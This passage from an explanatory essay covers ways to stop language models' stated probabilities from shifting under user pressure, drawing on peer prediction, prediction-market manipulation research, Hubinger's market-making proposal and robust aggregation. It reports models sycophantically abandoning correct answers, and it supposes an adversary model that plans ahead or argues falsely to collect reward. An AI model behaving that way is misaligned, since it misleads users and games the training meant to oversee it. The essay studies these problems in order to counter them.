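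The method can also fail when at least half of the participants are deceptive. In a test with four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, participants generally still scored better by being honest, even when most of the others were deceptive.

The method seems to work best in mathematics, where it is least needed because developers can usually check answers by other means. Average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematical topics, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

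*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a related idea to create training labels from a single model. Its algorithm looks for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for this second property:

mutual predictability = sum over questions of log₂(probability of this label given the labels of all the other questions)

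The researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. On average it scored about as well as a version trained on production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But if the questions contained users' opinions, labels that always matched the user would also be easy to predict from one another, so a developer should remove those opinions before creating the labels.

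### Peers that never see the user's message

A developer can put each peer model in a separate conversation that contains neither the user's message nor the other models' reports. Repeating the user's opinion then no longer helps a model predict its peer's answer, unless that opinion is evidence about the truth.

Such a peer could also help train stated probabilities. Suppose the peer is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If a model gives probability q to "high", the peer should say "high" with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. The developer can apply the Brier score to this figure and the peer's actual answer. If the model's warranted probability is p, its expected loss is

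0.36 × (q − p)² + a term that does not depend on q

The best report is q = p, as it is when scoring against a real outcome, but the incentive is only 36% as strong. This reward could teach a model how much weight to give testimony, which consistency training cannot do.

This works only if the peer's mistakes are independent of the model's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one dataset, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their random training seed, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.39.

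Shared mistakes make the peer's answer too easy to predict. Suppose the model and its peer are each right 80% of the time, so an honest model should report 80%. The table shows this example with the correlations that Hossain and colleagues found.

| Model and peer | Correlation between errors | Report with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 80% |
| A frontier model and a small open one | 0.07 | 84% |
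| Average pair among ten open-model judges | 0.21 | 91% |
| Same model, different training seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 99–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 100% |

If a model's peer were a copy of itself, the model would learn to be almost certain of everything. It would also learn to resist justified corrections, because when both copies make the same mistake, accepting a user's correction moves the model's report away from the peer's. The developer could show the peer the user's evidence without the user's insistence, but would then have to separate the two, as in consistency training.

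Separate conversations remove the effect of shared pressure but not of shared training. A small open model from another developer seems a better peer than a second copy of the same model, even though it is less accurate. The open models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right about 66% of the time, which would lower the strength of the incentive from 36% to about 10%. Asking more questions can make up for a weak incentive but cannot correct a bias from shared mistakes. The developer training the model would also need some questions with known answers to measure how often the peer is wrong and how often the two models make the same mistake.

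## Combining several reports so that one conversation cannot sway the result

A user can put pressure only on the copy of a model they are talking to. If the final probability also depends on reports from other conversations, other models or other people, the user has less control over it. Statisticians use the term "aggregation" for combining several reports into one. Prediction markets aggregate human forecasts and make it expensive to push the result.

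### The cost of moving a market price

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price of a share can serve as a probability. Small markets often have too few traders for anyone to find a partner. The economist Robin Hanson dealt with this by designing an automated market maker that always offers a price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, studies the version based on the logarithmic score. Anyone can change the market's probability from p to p′, and then receives

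b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not

Each trader is in effect paid according to the change in the logarithmic score since the previous report. If the amount is negative, the trader pays the market maker. The liquidity constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. When many people trade in turn, the scores of the intermediate reports cancel out, so the operator of a market that opens at 0.5 never loses more than b ln 2, or about 0.69b, however many people take part. With few traders, the mechanism becomes a simple scoring rule, as Hanson explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*.

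Suppose the price is 0.5 and a manipulator wants it to be 0.8. They have to buy 1.39b shares, which cost 0.92b. If the event happens, they make a profit of 0.47b, and if it doesn't, they lose the whole 0.92b. When 0.5 was the right probability, this is an average loss of 0.22b, and a trader who moves the price back to 0.5 can expect to earn the same amount. In general, the average loss is

b × [p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))]

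where p is both the original price and the right probability. The loss grows quickly with the size of the push:

| Price moved from 0.50 to | Cost of the shares | Average loss if 0.50 was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.11b | 0.005b |
| 0.65 | 0.36b | 0.05b |
| 0.80 | 0.92b | 0.22b |
| 0.95 | 2.30b | 0.83b |

A push of five points costs almost nothing on average, and correcting it earns almost nothing, so other traders may not bother.

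### Attempts to manipulate markets

In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some participants in a laboratory market a reason to distort the price. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other participants allowed for the bias when they decided which trades to accept. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theoretical reason why a manipulator may even help. In its model, traders don't know which price the manipulator is aiming for. Greater uncertainty about this can make prices more accurate, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so encourages people to become informed. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation.

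Real markets have also recovered from large attacks. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes how a single investor's sales on the site TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 points within minutes in October 2004. The price returned to its earlier level in less than an hour. If the investor wanted publicity, the attack succeeded, because it cost about $20,000 and won wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost about $200,000. A brief distortion can also matter in a chat, where the user may act on the number as soon as it appears.

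Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election. They made 11 trades worth $3,116, about 2% of all trading, and chose the side at random. Half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. Iowa ran two markets that depended on the same vote count, and when the researchers traded in only one, the price in the other did not move markedly. Other traders evidently didn't mistake the trades for news. The second market worked much like a neutral reference, since it showed what traders thought, unaffected by the researchers' trades.

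A larger experiment found effects that lasted much longer. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet mainly with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. They pushed a third of the prices up by five percentage points, pushed a third down by five points and left the rest alone. The gap between the first two groups closed slowly:

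| Time since the trades | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| One week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for markets with fewer traders. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, and prices again recovered only partly during the week they measured.

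The two field experiments conflict less than they appear to. An experiment with eleven trades can detect a large effect that fades but not a small one that lasts. The Manifold markets were also small, with an average of 27 traders, and a five-point push leaves a price that still looks plausible. Manifold's pricing rule differs from Hanson's, but there too a trader who pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.80 loses, on average, about 50 times as much as one who pushes it to 0.55.

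Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest another reason why a push can last. Some traders treat the price as evidence and adjust their beliefs towards it. The more they adjust, the less of the push they undo, and if they adopt the price completely, they undo none of it. Markets whose question also appeared on another forecasting site recovered 47% in a week, compared with 23% for the rest. One would expect this if an outside estimate makes traders rely less on the price, but the difference could be due to chance. A language model that reads its own lowered estimate from earlier in a conversation may similarly treat it as evidence.

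Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust prices that have not been manipulated. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people who used market prices to make decisions relied on them too little when they merely suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies as a result. Users who learn that a chatbot changes its stated confidence under pressure might likewise start to ignore that confidence when it is sound.

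### Nobody trades against the user

If 0.70 is right, an importer who moves a market from 0.70 to 0.50 loses 0.08b on average. In a conversation, the importer can ask a model "Are you sure?" any number of times without losing money, and nobody earns money by moving the model's probability back.

Training can do part of what traders do when they oppose a manipulator in a market. Stating 0.50 when 0.70 is warranted raises a model's average logarithmic loss by 0.08, the same amount the manipulator would lose in the market. But this penalty applies only during training, whereas traders watch the market price until the question closes.

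A developer could instead add a second model that argues for the original probability whenever a user tries to change it, but this model would also oppose good evidence. The developer should reward the second model only when its correction makes the probability more accurate, as a prediction market rewards a trader. Checking this requires a known outcome.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way round this in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. The training procedure uses a person's final opinion in place of the outcome:

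1. A predictor states the probability that the person will answer yes to a question at the end of the procedure.
2. An adversary writes an argument meant to move the predictor's estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

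The predictor's reward depends on how closely each of its estimates matches the probability the person settles on after reading everything. The adversary's reward depends on how far each argument moves the predictor's estimate. The predictor acts as a market maker, and the adversary as a trader who profits from any argument the price doesn't yet reflect. Suppose the predictor drops from 0.70 to 0.50 when the adversary asks "Are you sure?", but the person's final probability is 0.70. The predictor loses reward for the drop and learns to ignore the question, so the adversary then gains nothing by asking it. After training, the developer keeps only the predictor.

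The most serious weakness is that the predictor learns what a person will believe, which may not be true. If insistence changes the person's mind, the predictor will learn to yield to it too. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. The proposed remedy is to let the adversary question and inspect the earlier version of itself that wrote an argument, so that the adversary can earn a reward by exposing a lie.

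The procedure also needs both models to consider only the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could reveal its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger suggests training the predictor to help check for such planning, which is itself a research problem.

A third difficulty is that the person can read only so much. Someone who can add only two numbers at a time would need roughly 100 arguments to find the sum of 100 numbers. In a debate between two models, a judge has to follow only the part of the sum that the models dispute, which takes about seven steps. Hubinger replied that an argument could cite the predictor's estimates for each half of the list. The person would then be trusting estimates they can't check, and outside arithmetic, wrong estimates might support one another.

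Hubinger's post reports no experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as an alternative to debate. To prevent long-term manipulation, it also uses agents that cannot see past information.

### Why a median resists a minority of bad reports

Combining reports can limit manipulation even when nobody has money at stake. Suppose five reports of the same probability are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95, and the last two come from conversations in which a user pushed for a high number. The mean is 0.56, which is not close to any of the reports, while the median, or middle value, is 0.35.

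The two pressured reports cannot move the median outside the range of the other three, which is 0.30 to 0.35. This protection holds only while pressured reports are in the minority. If the user sways a third report, changing it from 0.35 to 0.90, the median jumps to 0.90.

A median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Someone who wants the result to be close to 0.90 can raise a mean by reporting 1 instead of 0.90, but this doesn't change a median that is already below 0.90. Reporting a value below the median could only move it further away. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed which rules make honesty the best choice when each person wants the result as close as possible to their own preferred value: the median and its close relatives, such as a median that includes some fixed extra reports.

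Developers can also discard extreme reports and average the rest. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study experts who each report "high" or "low" about a yes-or-no question, when up to k of them may lie and coordinate. They measure a rule by its regret, which is how much worse it does in the worst case than someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how the experts' information is related. If the error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the others. Under squared error, which the Brier score uses, the best rule is different, but under both rules the forecast stays flat, rises in a straight line, and then stays flat again as the number of "high" reports increases.

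The developer has to choose k well. In the example of five probabilities, dropping one report from each end leaves an average of 0.52, because one pressured report remains. Dropping two from each end leaves only the median.

Guo and Kong also found that the regret depends on the share of experts who are dishonest, not the total number of experts. Asking 50 copies of a model is no safer than asking five if the user sways two-fifths of them in both cases. This result assumes that the experts are equally accurate and that each gives one of two answers. In a more general setting, they show that even a small group of liars can distort the result of any rule, because an aggregator may have to rely on a few experts for crucial information.

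### What a median throws away

Taking the median limits the effect of conversational pressure because outliers barely move it, but an outlier can be the best-informed report. Suppose four instances of a model give 0.50 and a fifth, which has read a decisive customs ruling, gives 0.95. The median is 0.50, just as it would be if an insistent user had pushed the fifth instance to 0.95.

Combining honest reports is hard even without manipulation. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, use "robust" in a different sense from Guo and Kong. Their experts are honest, but the person who combines the forecasts doesn't know what evidence lies behind them. If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 0.70, Bayes' rule gives different answers depending on the probability they started from:

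| Starting probability | Warranted combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 |

In the last row, each forecaster found evidence against the claim, and the two pieces together are stronger than either alone. A mean or median would give 0.70 in every row.

Arieli and colleagues calculate the regret for several such cases, meaning how much a rule's squared error can exceed that of a fully informed expert. When one of two forecasters knows everything the other does and possibly more, a plain average can have a regret of 0.0625, while the best rule limits it to 0.0225. For two forecasters with independent evidence, Arieli and colleagues' rule limits regret to 0.0260, and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites a later method that limits it to 0.0226. With many forecasters and an unknown starting probability, no rule does appreciably better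 in the worst case than always answering 50%. All these figures are for the worst case, and an ordinary average may do much better on typical questions.

The two kinds of robustness conflict because an aggregator has to give weight to an unusual report to pool evidence, but has to limit that report's influence to resist manipulation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists strategic experts among the open questions in robust aggregation. A developer can avoid part of the conflict by giving every instance the same evidence, so that no crucial fact is available to only one of them.

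### Reports that have read the same pressured text

The simplest panel consists of several answers to one prompt. Averaging them removes random variation but leaves any error they share:

expected squared error = (shared error)² + variance of one report ÷ number of reports

Suppose a user's insistence lowers every report by 0.20 on average, and the reports vary as much as Llama's did in Guo and Cui's experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.116. The typical error is then 0.23 for one report, 0.21 for the average of five and 0.20 for the average of a million. Averaging helps even less when a model's reports hardly vary, which is why Andrews and Sarkar got only a modest gain from it.

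A median can make matters worse. If each report gives in to the user with the same probability, independently of the others, the median gives in when more than half of them do:

| Chance that one report gives in | Median of 5 gives in | Median of 15 gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Adding reports helps if fewer than half usually give in to pressure and hurts if more than half do. Copies of one model that read the same message are also far from independent, which is the same problem that lets them earn rewards together in peer prediction. In the extreme case, they all give in or all resist, and adding more copies makes no difference.

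Paraphrasing the question varies its wording and so averages out errors that depend on format. It doesn't help with pressure if every paraphrase still says that the user is sure of the answer. Using different models reduces the mistakes they share, but less than one might hope. If n reports have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between three frontier models, three reports are worth 1.4. At 0.21, their average for ten open models, ten reports are worth 3.5. Different models can also share a tendency to agree with users, and these correlations don't measure it.

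Asking for the probability in a fresh conversation removes the conversational pressure. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to do this. When a user challenged models, far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and many of the answers that gained confidence on the second turn had just changed from right to wrong. A developer who asked for the probability at the end of such a conversation, or kept the most confident of several reports, could easily pick a wrong answer.

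Telling a model to ignore earlier pressure leaves the text of that pressure in the prompt. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) sets out a test that compares this instruction with deleting, shortening, summarising or reconstructing the conversation. In each case, the test checks whether the model still gives the user's wrong answer a higher probability than it does in a conversation that never contained pressure.

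However, restarting the conversation does not supply knowledge the model lacks. Tran examined 81 questions that a model kept getting wrong and found that resetting the chat corrected none of them. Across four models, adding a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67–76% of such errors, while adding one without the answer corrected 2–12%. A user who has found the relevant customs ruling may be supplying such a sentence, and a completely fresh conversation would omit it.

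### Extracting the evidence first

A developer can keep conversational pressure out of a probability estimate by splitting the work between two instances of a model. The first reads the conversation and writes down the question and the evidence. The second, a fresh instance, receives only these notes and states the probability. Unlike the two-pass method, this design passes on only text, so a developer can use it with a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible.

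Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested an early form of the idea. The model first rewrites the prompt to keep only the relevant parts, then answers from the rewritten version alone. Part of the instruction asks for text that would be "good context for providing an unbiased answer" (quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). They tested the method on factual questions, mathematical word problems and long written answers, with opinions or irrelevant details added to the prompts. It made answers more factual and objective and reduced sycophancy. These results don't show whether a stated probability would move by the right amount when the user supplies real evidence, because they measure the answers.

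For the importer, who is right 60% of the time, the notes might include the user's disagreement, how reliable the user is on such questions, and the content of any ruling the user pasted in. They would leave out the user's annoyance and the second and third times the user repeated the same objection. A fresh instance that would otherwise report 0.70 should then report 0.61. Errors in the notes would affect this number. If the notes omit the disagreement, the instance will report 0.70, and if they list the three objections as three people's opinions, it should report 0.41.

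Notes can omit important information. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives the example of a user choosing a laptop. A compressed history can preserve the budget and the options, while the full conversation also shows who proposed each option and how the user reacted. Omitting the reactions helps here, but the notes should record who said what, because the weight of testimony depends on its source. They should also record how the user chose any documents, since a selection of genuine documents can mislead.

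The extracting instance reads the whole conversation, so the user can put pressure on it too. It might describe the user's evidence in more detail, or present a guess as a fact. Every fresh instance then reads the same slanted notes, so taking the median of their reports doesn't correct the slant. Using several extractors wouldn't solve this, because they would all read the same insistent messages. Even naming the user's preferred answer is risky, since Tran found that inserting a wrong answer could overwrite correct answers that a model had otherwise kept. The notes should list the possible answers evenly and identify the user's favourite only when recording the user's opinion as testimony.

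Some of these faults are easy to catch. If the notes have to quote the conversation word for word, a program can check that each quotation appears in it. Omissions are harder to detect, but a developer can look for them with pairs of scripted conversations that contain the same facts and the same opinion from the user. In one, the user states the opinion once, politely, and in the other, the user repeats it angrily for ten turns. The fresh instances should report the same probability for both, apart from random variation, and any consistent difference must have come through the notes.

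A second set of scripts should vary the evidence and hold the tone constant, because an extractor that leaves out everything the user says would pass the first test. Once the notes pass both tests, averaging several fresh reports is worthwhile because the remaining variation is mostly random. The software should then show the average directly to the user, because if the model in the original conversation passes it on, an insistent user can still talk that model into softening it.
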